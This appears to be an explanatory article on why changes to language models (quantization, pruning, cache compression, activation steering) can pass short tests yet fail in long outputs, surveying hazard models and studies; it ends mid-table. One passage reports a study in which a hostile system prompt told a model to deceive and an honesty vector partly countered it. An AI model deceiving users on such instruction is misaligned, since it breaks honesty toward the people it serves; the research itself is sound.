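# Delayed failures in long language-model outputs and the tests that miss them

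## What is a delayed failure, and how can a test miss one?

A delayed failure is a breakdown in a language model's output that usually begins after a test of the model would have ended. The idea applies mainly to models that engineers have altered after training, by storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, deleting some of them, or pushing the model's internal state in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Engineers then check that the altered model still works, often on outputs of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). In use, the same model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or work for hours as an agent, with software that lets it run commands, call other programs and read the results. If the damage takes several thousand tokens to appear, the model passes such a check and breaks down in use.

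### How a model writes, and what people change in it

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling routine picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the result. For an output y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x, the probability of the whole is therefore a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

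*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) writes every action of an agent in this form, with the earlier history of the run in place of the prompt. An error at token 300 therefore becomes part of the input for token 301 and every later token. Models in use generate text this way, which is called free-running generation. In teacher-forced measurements, researchers instead feed the model a fixed text and record how well it predicts each token. The model's own errors never enter its input, so its teacher-forced score can be good even when its free-running output goes wrong.

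Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each new token draws on the earlier ones. For every token, each layer computes a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with each token, and earlier text influences the next token only through it.

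An intervention is any change to a trained model or to how it runs. Activation steering is an intervention that changes the model's activations, the vectors of numbers passed from layer to layer, but not its weights. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi et al., 2026) gives the usual operation as h ← h + λv, where h is the activation vector at the newest token, v is a direction that corresponds to a concept such as sycophancy, and λ is the strength. The software repeats this addition for every token until the output ends.

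Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, at lower precision, for example in 4 bits per number instead of 16, rounding each number to the nearest value the smaller format can hold. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network, preferably those that contribute least. Cache compression leaves the weights unchanged and shrinks the KV cache, either by discarding the entries for some earlier tokens or by keeping them in a coarser form. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Developers use it to add a skill, a tone or a habit of refusing certain requests.

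To attribute a late failure to an intervention, a tester needs to compare the run with an unmodified baseline, which is the same model run without the intervention on the same prompts and to the same length. This is necessary because long runs can fail even when the tester hasn't changed the model. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, used models as their providers served them and recorded one run in which an agent issued the same command 877 times in a row.

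### Onset, hazard and survival

The onset of a failure is the position of the token where it begins. The failure may be degeneration (a collapse into repetition, incoherent text or empty continuation) or something less conspicuous, such as a wrong step in a proof. The evaluation horizon is the number of tokens, turns or steps that a test lets the model produce before scoring. The deployment horizon is the number the model produces in real use. A delayed failure is one whose onset usually lies beyond the evaluation horizon.

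A failure's onset is the point where the fault that led to it first enters the output, which can be long before anyone notices. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed agent runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. The annotator was a language model and most of the runs were short, with a median of 9 steps in one group and 33 in another, so these fractions may not hold for runs of thousands of steps. A test that stopped one of the studied runs halfway would often have included the onset but recorded no failure. Running the test longer would help only if it reached the symptom, and scoring the existing text more closely might work just as well.

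The hazard h(t) is the probability that a failure begins at token t, given that none has begun before. From it follows the survival curve, the share of outputs that have not failed by length T:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

If the hazard is the same at every token, this reduces to S(T) = (1 − h)^T.

In an invented example, a quantized model falls into endless repetition with a hazard of 0.00001 per token, or one chance in 100,000. Within 256 tokens, 0.26% of its outputs fail, rising to 4% within 4,096 tokens and 63% within 100,000. A tester who runs 100 prompts to 256 tokens each observes 25,600 tokens, and the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − 0.00001)^25,600, or 77%. The tester would then accurately report no failures in 100 trials, but a user whose runs last 100,000 tokens would still lose almost two in three. The number of failure-free tokens needed to certify a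 model depends on how long its outputs will be in deployment, and for long outputs it is far more than 25,600.

Each of those 100 outputs is a censored output, meaning that it ended, or the test cut it off, before any failure, so its onset, if it had one, is unknown. It should be counted as 256 tokens of exposure without a failure. Counting it as a success generalizes from the first 256 tokens to the model's behavior at any length.

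Censoring also distorts comparisons when an intervention changes how much the model writes. Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering mostly shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model and lengthened those of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. If two models have the same hazard per token, the one that writes less will show fewer failures per answer only because it has fewer chances to fail.

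A constant hazard is a simplification. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) estimated hazards token by token for GPT-3.5, now an old model. At each position they tried the plausible alternative tokens and sampled 30 continuations from each. They defined the hazard as the probability of drawing an alternative that would sharply change the distribution of final answers, rather than the probability of a breakdown. Small hazards accumulated slowly along most of a text, and a few tokens had large ones. Average survival to the end of the answer ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. (The paper prints the survival function as one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise with length, but the falling curves it reports fit the standard product above.) A single h is therefore at best an average over many positions, which is good enough for a first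 calculation but doesn't show where in a text the hazard is high.

### Constant hazard, rising hazard, and a break

The information a short test gives depends on how the hazard changes with position. For each of the three invented models below, 63% of outputs fail by token 100,000.

| Hazard per token | Failed by token 256 | Failed by token 4,096 | Failed by token 100,000 | Chance that 100 tests of 256 tokens show no failure | Chance that 100 tests of 4,096 tokens show no failure |
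|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.00001 | 0.26% | 4.0% | 63% | 77% | 1.7% |
| Rising: 0.0000000002 × position | 0.0007% | 0.17% | 63% | 99.9% | 85% |
| Break: zero up to token 50,000, then 0.00002 | 0% | 0% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

With a constant hazard, an output that hasn't yet failed is as likely to fail at token 200 as at token 90,000. The chance of seeing a failure therefore depends only on the total number of tokens tested, so a tester who can't run one output of 100,000 tokens can learn about as much from 391 outputs of 256 tokens.

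That exchange fails badly when the hazard rises with length, as it would if each small error made the next one more likely. In the second row, the tester would need about 150,000 outputs of 256 tokens, or about 39 million tokens in all, to expect a single failure, while a single run of 100,000 tokens fails more than half the time.

A break is even worse. Suppose a compressed cache has a fixed number of slots and discards nothing until they are full. Until then, the altered model behaves exactly like the unmodified baseline. A million tests that end before that point would all pass, and the pass rate would provide no information about what happens afterwards.

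A tester with only short outputs cannot tell which row applies, because all three models will most likely show no failures in 100 tests. Forecasting from that record to token 100,000 requires an assumption about the shape of the hazard, and the evidence for that assumption cannot come from short outputs.

### How long the tests are, and how long the runs are

Deshpande and colleagues observe that most earlier steering studies stopped generation below 128 tokens. They cite six studies in their introduction, which is not a systematic survey and covers only steering. They ran their own study at 256 tokens, which they describe as long-horizon generation, and argue that the extra length exposes failures that emerge only over longer spans. However, their comparison of settings used 256 tokens throughout, so it cannot show which failures the second 128 tokens added. The comparison covered 320 combinations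 of concept, method, model and strength, with 100 prompts for each. This produced 32,000 outputs and up to 8.2 million tokens, but no output went past token 256. The study is therefore a strong test for failures with a constant hazard, but it cannot detect a break at token 300.

Steering tests with longer outputs have begun to appear. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, allowed up to 6,144 tokens per answer in one experiment. In another, it examined 789 answers totaling 1.93 million tokens, or about 2,400 per answer.

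Anthropic's *Models overview*, which describes its current Claude models, gives limits of 128,000 output tokens per request, 500 times the window of Deshpande and colleagues, and one million tokens of context. Most requests will stay well below these limits. For ordinary agent work, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens per run, with each run limited to 100 steps.

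Among the longest deployments, the runs Desai and colleagues logged had a median of 7.6 million tokens, an average of 27.2 million and a maximum of 877.4 million. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, had teams of agents spend close to a week building a web browser and more than three weeks on another project. Hundreds of agents shared the browser work, so a week of project time is not a week of unbroken output from one model. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, across many sessions. These agents have no fixed deployment horizon, so any constant hazard above zero will eventually produce a failure.

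In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of the coding agent Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. As of early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A short test may therefore be a fair guide to the typical turn, but it can miss failures that appear only in the long ones. People are also least likely to be reading along during those turns. In the same study, human involvement was less common for complex actions than for simple ones.

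### Tokens, turns and steps

These lengths do not all measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues count input and output together, and an agent's software resends the accumulated history to the model at every call. Across their 1,300 runs, the models wrote 192.7 million tokens, roughly 0.5% of the total. That is about 148,000 written tokens per run, nearly 600 times the length of a 256-token test but far less than 27 million. Token use depends as much on the surrounding software as on the task. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run under one agent program and 4.8 million under another.

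Turns and steps don't convert reliably to tokens either. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* states formally that a cutoff at the same step gives different token lengths in different runs, because a step can be one short command or a long file. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the limit in one of its agent tests from 100 turns to 250, the evaluation horizon in tokens still depended on the model. The firm now reports output tokens and time per task separately.

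Wang and colleagues add tool calls, clock time, sessions and changes to outside systems to the possible measures of length, and conclude that no single step count defines a long task. In one of their examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, renaming an account and messaging the wrong person. It then waited 81 turns for a reply. They also distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches. Repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty, so failure may cause a long run as well as occur during one.

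The right unit for measuring exposure depends on the intervention. Steering of the kind Deshpande and colleagues describe acts once per generated token, so the number of generated tokens is the natural measure. A compressed cache fills with everything the model reads, so total context is the better measure, though it can shrink when the agent's software replaces old history with a summary. For a fine-tuned habit of refusing harmful requests, the number of conversational turns may matter more than either. A tester who reports "100 steps without failure" hasn't specified how many tokens the model wrote or how full its cache became.

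## Why would a change that looks harmless at first do damage later?

An intervention can barely worsen a model's prediction of each token and still ruin a long output, because every token the model writes, and every key and value it stores, becomes input for later tokens. The amount of damage depends on whether an error fades within a few sentences or makes further errors more likely.

### Errors that return as input

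Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, a benchmark of how well small networks reproduce memorized strings of symbols, use the chain rule of probability to write the chance of an error-free output. If eⱼ is the probability that symbol j is wrong, given that every symbol before it was right, then

P(no error in k symbols) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₖ)

This is the same survival curve, where the failure is the first wrong symbol and eⱼ is the hazard at position j. The identity holds exactly even if errors depend on each other or are more likely at some positions. The chance of at least one error is also at most the sum of the eⱼ. To guarantee from this bound that a 100,000-token output has a 99% chance of containing no errors, a tester would need an average hazard below one in ten million.

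Engineers usually check a modified model with a teacher-forced score, most often perplexity, which is based on the average log probability the model gives to each actual next token of a fixed text. Rare failures barely change this average. Suppose quantization raises the chance of a fatal token, one that ruins the output, from one in a million to one in 100,000 and takes that probability evenly from all the other tokens. Perplexity rises by about a thousandth of one percent, which no benchmark would detect. But the share of 100,000-token outputs that contain no fatal token falls from 90% to 37%.

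Teacher forcing, which feeds a model the correct preceding symbols at every step, also hides what happens after a mistake. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues at about 0.2 million parameters, the network RWKV predicted single symbols slightly better than the network GRU (a loss of 0.039 against 0.047, where lower is better). But RWKV reproduced a 100-symbol continuation exactly in only five of eight runs, while GRU did so in all eight. The comparison used tiny models and repeating strings, and Chen and colleagues warn against extrapolating to natural language.

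In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly measured how a language model's past mistakes affect its later accuracy. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total, so the task required no planning or knowledge from training. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried over from earlier turns did not count as a new mistake.

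The largest models tested, above 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, a condition that resembles a teacher-forced test. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones. An intervention that causes a few extra errors early on could therefore raise the error rate for the rest of the run.

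Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show this effect. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns had weakened those turns' influence. Most long agent runs now use reasoning models, so the effect may be weaker in current use than the main result implies. It would matter again if an intervention damaged the reasoning.

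### Entering a loop and staying in it

Repetition is a common form of degeneration, and it needs no wrong fact or failed calculation to start. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, a study of repetition in pruned models, split the process into entry and persistence. Let L be the set of recent contexts from which a model tends to produce the same phrase again, and let τ be the position at which an output first reaches L. The entry risk by length T is

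R_T = P(τ ≤ T)

Inside the loop, the persistence ρ is the probability that the next token keeps the output there. If the loop has to last ℓ steps before it counts as degeneration, their bound is

P(degeneration by length T) ≤ R_T × ρ^ℓ

where ρ now stands for the highest persistence anywhere in the loop region.

Longer outputs have a higher R_T, the chance of entering the loop region at least once. If the chance of entry is the same at every token, R_T rises with length like any constant-hazard failure. Small shifts in probability change ρ, the chance of staying in the loop at each step, and their effect compounds over many steps. Raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of staying in the loop for 50 steps from 0.5% to 61%. The bound allows for only one visit to the loop region. A very long output could enter, escape and enter again, and could get trapped on any visit, so its true risk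 can be higher than the bound.

Changing a few probabilities is enough because of how the software samples tokens. In nucleus sampling, it keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%, discards the rest and draws from what remains. If tokens in the set that continue the loop have total probability a, and those that leave it have total probability e, the probability of continuing is ρ = a/(a + e). Moving eight percentage points from the leaving tokens to the repeating ones raises ρ from 0.90 to 0.99. A small shift can also affect whether the text enters a loop. A token just outside the set can't be drawn, but a slight shift that admits it gives it a chance every time a similar context comes up.

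Lee and colleagues argue that pruning does two kinds of harm. A smaller network can't reproduce all the distinctions the original made, so it gives more probability to tokens the original would have rejected, and where the original gave several good continuations nearly equal probability, it strongly favours one.

Their best evidence that a few tokens decide the outcome comes from an unpruned model. They generated 1,000 outputs, found where each loop began, replaced only the loop's first two tokens with likely alternatives, and let the model continue. The share of outputs with loops fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always took the most probable token. A fresh random draw alone would have caused some of the drop under nucleus sampling, but always taking the most probable token involves no randomness, so the two changed tokens must account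 for that drop.

When the researchers repeated a sentence ten times in the input of a conventionally fine-tuned pruned model, the probability of continuing the repetition rose quickly and then levelled off near its maximum. An output that has repeated itself several times is therefore much less likely to recover than one that has just started repeating. However, these experiments used outputs of only 100 to 200 tokens, so they cannot be used to estimate how often loops start at token 50,000.

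### Damage in the stored state

A model can also carry damage forward without writing a visibly wrong token, because it rereads its stored keys and values at every later step. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why activation steering can become unstable. When the software adds a steering vector at one layer, the layers above compute and store keys and values from the altered activations. At the next token, the model reads those altered entries and receives the steering vector again. As the altered entries accumulate, the steering becomes stronger than the engineer chose.

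As an alternative to repeated steering, Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache once, after the model has read the prompt and before it writes anything. The software never recomputes those entries, so the edit can't build up in them. It still influences every later token that attends to them, which affects what those tokens store. Belitsky and colleagues call their argument against repeated steering an intuition, and their main results don't show the instability it describes. Across six small models and four question sets, ordinary activation steering never scored more than four points below the unsteered model. The question sets call for fairly short answers, so the results don't show what repeated steering does over a long output.

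A simple invented model shows what would decide the matter. Let x be the error in the stored state, δ the new error an intervention adds at every step, and a the share of the old error that carries over:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + δ

A small change can add an error δ at every step, while each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor a. If a is below 1, the total error levels off at δ/(1 − a). If a equals 1, it grows steadily throughout the run, and if a is above 1, it grows exponentially. A short test can't always distinguish these cases. After 256 steps, the error is 253δ with a = 0.9999 and 256δ with a = 1, but only the first will level off, at 10,000δ. The same calculation applies to models that keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary they rewrite at each token, when quantization rounds that state at every step.

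Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, propose that stored history can trap an output even without a continuing outside push. In their toy model, a point moves left or right at random, but the average of its past positions tilts the odds of the next move. A chance run to the left therefore makes further leftward moves more likely. The point keeps exploring both sides if the temperature, or amount of randomness, is above a critical value, and otherwise gets stuck on one. Shrinking the stored average by one part in 10,000 at each step was enough to free it.

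The paper presents the toy model only as a qualitative analogy, but it also reports a test of the idea on real language models. Damping the most persistent patterns in the stored values raised the share of outputs that avoided collapse from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7. Because the change was made in the cache rather than in the next-token probabilities, this is good evidence that stored state helps sustain the collapse. If real models have a critical point of this kind, an intervention that makes a model slightly more confident could push it past that point and cause damage far out of proportion to the size of the change.

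### A fixed budget for error

Many tasks tolerate some error. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures the distance between the model's output and a correct one, and accepts the output if that distance is within a tolerance. As the output drifts, it has less room for further error. If the tolerance is ten points, a slip that adds three points is harmless at the start, but it causes a failure once the output has drifted eight points, because the total is then eleven.

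The result rests on several assumptions:

- Adding more text never brings the output closer to the correct one, so the model can't undo an error.
- New errors add to old ones.
- The right continuation changes only slightly when the earlier text changes slightly.
- At every step there is at least a probability ε of a token bad enough to exceed the whole budget on its own.

Let G be the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the next token's error would have fitted the full budget but not the part that is left. Then for an output of L tokens and any D ≥ 0,

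P(output within budget, and G ≥ D) ≤ e^−(εL + D)

With D = 0, the chance of an acceptable output falls at least as fast as e^−εL. This exponential decline comes almost entirely from the last assumption, that the hazard never drops below ε, which is enough by itself to produce it. The budget adds D, which makes the hazard higher for runs that have drifted further.

The budget idea is more informative when no single token is fatal. Suppose each token uses an average of 0.001 points of a ten-point budget, with little variation. Nearly all outputs pass at 5,000 tokens, and nearly all fail by 15,000. If an intervention doubles the average use per token, the model fails at half the length. In a 256-token test, the changed model would use about 5% of the budget instead of 3%, so both models would pass.

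Majumdar expects drift to spread less in code than in poetry, because a line of code's correctness depends mostly on nearby code, while a wrong word in a poem can spoil a rhyme or image far away. A checker that finds and repairs errors resets the drift, and such checkers are easier to build for code. An agent that runs its own tests gets some of this protection, much more than an agent drafting a long report.

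### Do errors have to compound exponentially?

The best-known argument that they do is short. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, an output of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this form of it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in 2023. Sinha and colleagues turn it around to find the number of steps H at which a model with accuracy p per step still succeeds with probability s:

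H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If per-step accuracy is constant and the model never corrects its own errors, a model with 99.9% accuracy has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps. At 99.8%, it has the same chance of completing only 346, so a change that lowers per-step accuracy by just a tenth of a percentage point halves the usable length. Sinha and colleagues offer this calculation as an illustration, and in their own experiments accuracy did not stay constant.

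*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still defends the argument. It holds that a model can't roll back an early error, and that small gaps in log probability add up along the sequence, distorting its total probability exponentially. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to the probability of one exact sequence of tokens. Most tasks accept many different sequences, so a large distortion in the probability of one doesn't necessarily mean that the output has failed.

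One objection is that errors are very unevenly spread. Arbuzov and colleagues separate k key tokens, where the model commits to a fact or a logical step, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The error rate on tokens that don't involve a key decision, e_non, is expected to approach zero as context accumulates. Reliability then depends on how k, the number of key decisions, grows with the output length n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is far slower than exponential decay. If k grows like the square root of n, reliability falls as a stretched exponential, which is faster than a power law but slower than an exponential. If k stops growing because the task needs a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling too.

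The unevenness is well supported. Bigelow and colleagues found it in the token-by-token hazards of GPT-3.5, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. But a fixed 9% doesn't support Arbuzov and colleagues' argument, because the number of key tokens, k, then grows in proportion to the output length, n, and the chance of success again decays exponentially. With a 1% error rate at key tokens, an output of 10,000 tokens succeeds 37% of the time if k is the square root of n, and about 0.01% of the time if k is 9% of n. Their argument requires k to grow more slowly than n, which they offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that no one has measured k and both error rates together on a single benchmark.

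Uneven errors also make teacher-forced scores less trustworthy. In one study, task performance was closely related to perplexity on the key tokens but almost unrelated to perplexity on the other 91%. An intervention that worsened predictions only on the key tokens could therefore do serious damage without changing the overall average much.

The other main objection is that models can correct themselves. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a small transformer continue openings taken from Wikipedia and openings it had written itself. If errors accumulated, the model's own openings should have led to worse continuations, and the gap should have widened as the openings got longer. On most measures the gap was below 1%, and it hardly changed as the openings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Even after an opening of shuffled words, the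 model drifted back toward ordinary prose.

This result is compatible with the running-total experiment. He et al. measured whether text resembles normal writing, and a model can return to normal writing from almost any starting point. In the running-total experiment, however, the wrong sums in the history serve as examples for the next one. The openings He et al. used were also very short by current standards.

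*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but miss the identical error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The paper's theory ties the blind spot to an operator that describes how an error spreads from step to step. The threshold is where the operator's largest growth factor, which is much like *a* in the stored-error example, reaches 1.

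Self-correction is partly a tendency that a prompt can trigger, and an intervention might weaken it. After quantization, a model could make no more errors than before but correct fewer of them. A short test would probably miss this, because few outputs would contain an error to correct.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, go further and argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's next-token predictions were from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference, and called this distance Dₜ at turn t. In their model,

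Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + noise − δₜ

where g pulls the distance back when it gets large and δₜ is the effect of reminding the model of its goal. If the pull is strong enough, then for some λ between 0 and 1,

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D₀ − D*| + (u − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here D* is the level at which drift settles, u is the largest possible noise, and δ̄ is the average effect of reminders. The influence of the starting point fades, and drift then stays within a band around D*.

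The researchers gave models a writing task with fixed rules and eight turns of increasingly contradictory requests. They also had models play customers of a shop and an airline. The distance did not keep growing in either setting. Reminders cut the average distance by 6% to 12% for the simulated customers.

The evidence for a restoring pull is weaker. Fitting the change in D from one turn to the next against its current value gave slopes mostly near −1 or steeper, but independent noise around a fixed average also gives a slope of −1, with no gradual pull. In the writing task, the estimated settling level for one of the models rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The results are good evidence that drift didn't accumulate over conversations of this length, but they provide little evidence about conversations of hundreds of turns.

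Even if drift levels off, a model can still fail on long runs. If an intervention raises the level where drift settles, and the chance of failure depends on that level, then the chance of failure at each step settles at a higher constant value, and the share of runs that haven't yet failed still falls exponentially with length. Stable drift would make shorter tests more useful, though, because once outputs have reached the settled level, many moderately long runs could stand in for a few very long ones.

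### What each account predicts

| Account | Hazard as the output grows | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | Constant | Exponential decline |
| Errors that encourage more errors, where failure takes several | Rising | Slow decline at first, then faster |
| Loops that an output seldom leaves | Roughly constant, if entry is equally likely throughout | Exponential decline at the entry rate |
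| Stored error that doesn't fade | Rising, or a jump at a critical point | Nearly flat, then a drop |
| A budget spent in small amounts | Near zero, then steeply rising | Flat, then a cliff |
| Errors at key tokens that become rarer | Falling | Power law, stretched exponential or a plateau |
| Drift that settles | Rising to a level, then constant | Exponential decline after an initial period |

It is hard to tell which row fits by plotting failures against length, as the debate over AI agents shows. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task, so each agent has a half-life. Ord later concluded from an analysis by Gus Hamilton that this rate probably declines as a task goes on, which would mean that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life predicts.

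*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling average hazard can't establish that the hazard falls within individual runs, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all prompts have a constant hazard of 0.0001 per token and the other half 0.000001. The average hazard starts at about 0.00005. By token 50,000, nearly all the risky runs have failed, and the average among the survivors is about 0.0000017, a thirtyfold drop even though the hazard within each run stayed constant.

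Running each task more than once helps separate the two explanations. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2t does. If the hazard rises within a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed. Zhao applied this test to public data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in the first release of the data, the results suggested a rising hazard, at least over part of the range. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long each task takes a human. Even the clearer result could have arisen because human time measures difficulty only loosely, and Zhao concludes that only experiments that run the same task at several lengths can settle the question.

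## Does activation steering break down over long outputs?

Some forms of activation steering break down over long outputs. In one 20-turn test, a model steered with the same vector at every token became repetitive, while the unsteered model stayed fluent to the end. The researchers had chosen the steering strength based on the first turn. In another test, a model steered only at paragraph breaks showed no build-up of damage over answers of about 2,400 tokens. Other studies also report steered models collapsing, but they attribute the collapse mainly to the strength or direction of the steering and don't establish that longer outputs make it more likely.

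### Where the vector goes, and how often

As before, steering adds a concept direction v, scaled by a strength a, to an activation h:

h′ = h + a·v

Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations for texts that show the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. The standard method of this kind is contrastive activation addition (CAA).

The formula doesn't specify which tokens receive the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four choices from earlier work: every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every token the model writes, or all tokens of both. For Google's Gemma, the highest strength used was 3 with the vector on all tokens, 5 with it on the whole prompt, and 50 with it on either the last prompt token or the output alone. Steering the whole prompt seems to have a large effect, probably because the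 model uses the prompt's keys and values to compute every later token. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in Llama-3.3-70B when a hostile system prompt told it to deceive. Adding an honesty vector to all tokens raised the model's honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, but adding it only to the response raised it to just 38.

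Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different units. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the vector to each activation, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation itself. Herbster and colleagues use the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest activation as their unit. Their best setting for honesty was a strength of 4, which on the first scale would add a vector four times as long as the activation.

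### A million tokens of self-fed text

The longest test of steering comes from an art installation. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, the opening paragraph of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* and had it continue the story. At each step, the model read its 10 to 100 most recent passages and wrote up to 150 more tokens. The longest runs had 8,464 steps, or up to 1.27 million tokens.

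The steering vector pointed from stormy passages of the novella to calm ones, and the software added or subtracted it at the newest token throughout. The researchers wanted the generated story to follow the novella's course from calm to hurricane and back. They tried 224 combinations of layer and strength on single continuations, discarded those that a language model rated too incoherent, and kept eight. Static steering used whichever of the eight had come closest to the desired storminess in those single-turn tests. Adaptive steering generated a continuation with each of the eight settings and kept the continuation whose activations best matched the target.

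In the 529-step runs, a judge model labelled 65% of passages degenerate under static steering, 58% under adaptive steering and 50% with no steering. The figure was 44% when a new instruction at each step described the weather in words and no vector was used. Degenerate passages included those that collapsed into repetition, those where the story left the ship for somewhere else, such as a hospital, and those where the model began to apologize to the reader.

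The high unsteered rate means that most of these failures would probably have happened without the vector. Without an unsteered baseline, a tester would have attributed the full 65% failure rate to steering, rather than just the 15-percentage-point increase. The effect of steering also differed by type of failure. Stories wandered under every method, incoherent language rose most under static steering, and assistant-style remarks appeared almost only in steered runs.

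The text was also somewhat rough before any long run began, so the excess isn't necessarily late damage. In the single-turn tests, the eight chosen settings averaged 3.5 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own passages.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much a bad context harms what follows. They took stretches of ten passages from the runs and had the unsteered model write the next one. After ten clean passages, 82% of continuations were clean, compared with only 28% after ten degenerate ones. Early damage therefore carries forward, as it did in the running-total experiment, although the model sometimes recovered even after ten degenerate passages.

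Based on the same figures, the first failure probably comes early in most runs. If 18% of continuations go wrong even after clean text, more than half of runs will contain a degenerate passage within four steps, or 600 tokens. For this small model and this broad definition of failure, a moderately short test would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Steering could not repair the damage either. Constantly adding a vector that pointed away from degenerate text raised the share of clean continuations after contaminated contexts by 1.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from no change. The share rose by about 15 points when the researchers instead used a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) to check each continuation and regenerated the bad ones.

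In the 8,464-step runs, both unsteered and adaptively steered, the judge labelled 79% to 92% of passages degenerate. These runs all used the 100-passage context, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 529-step averages. The judge never scored static steering, the form closest to ordinary use, beyond 529 steps. Wei and colleagues plot the share of clean passages against the step number, but they don't report when each run first failed, so the experiment doesn't provide a hazard rate for steered or unsteered text.

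The design was also unlikely to reveal damage that builds up in the KV cache. Each step began from the text of recent passages. If the software recomputed the keys and values for that text, as a moving window normally requires, steered entries stayed in the cache for no more than 150 tokens. The experiment would then have tested mainly whether damage spreads through the text.

### Conversations with the vector left on

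Xenos and colleagues kept the cache in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, with replies of up to 300 tokens. They tuned every steering method on the first turn and ran 30 conversations per method, covering five concepts such as islands or mathematical operations. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Method | Fluent replies | Replies that express the concept |
|---|---|---|
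| No steering | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| CAA | 65% → 13% | 51% → 50% |
| RepE | 39% → 6% | 30% → 34% |
| Linear-AcT | 83% → 76% | 66% → 59% |
| CCS | 98% → 83% | 95% → 98% |

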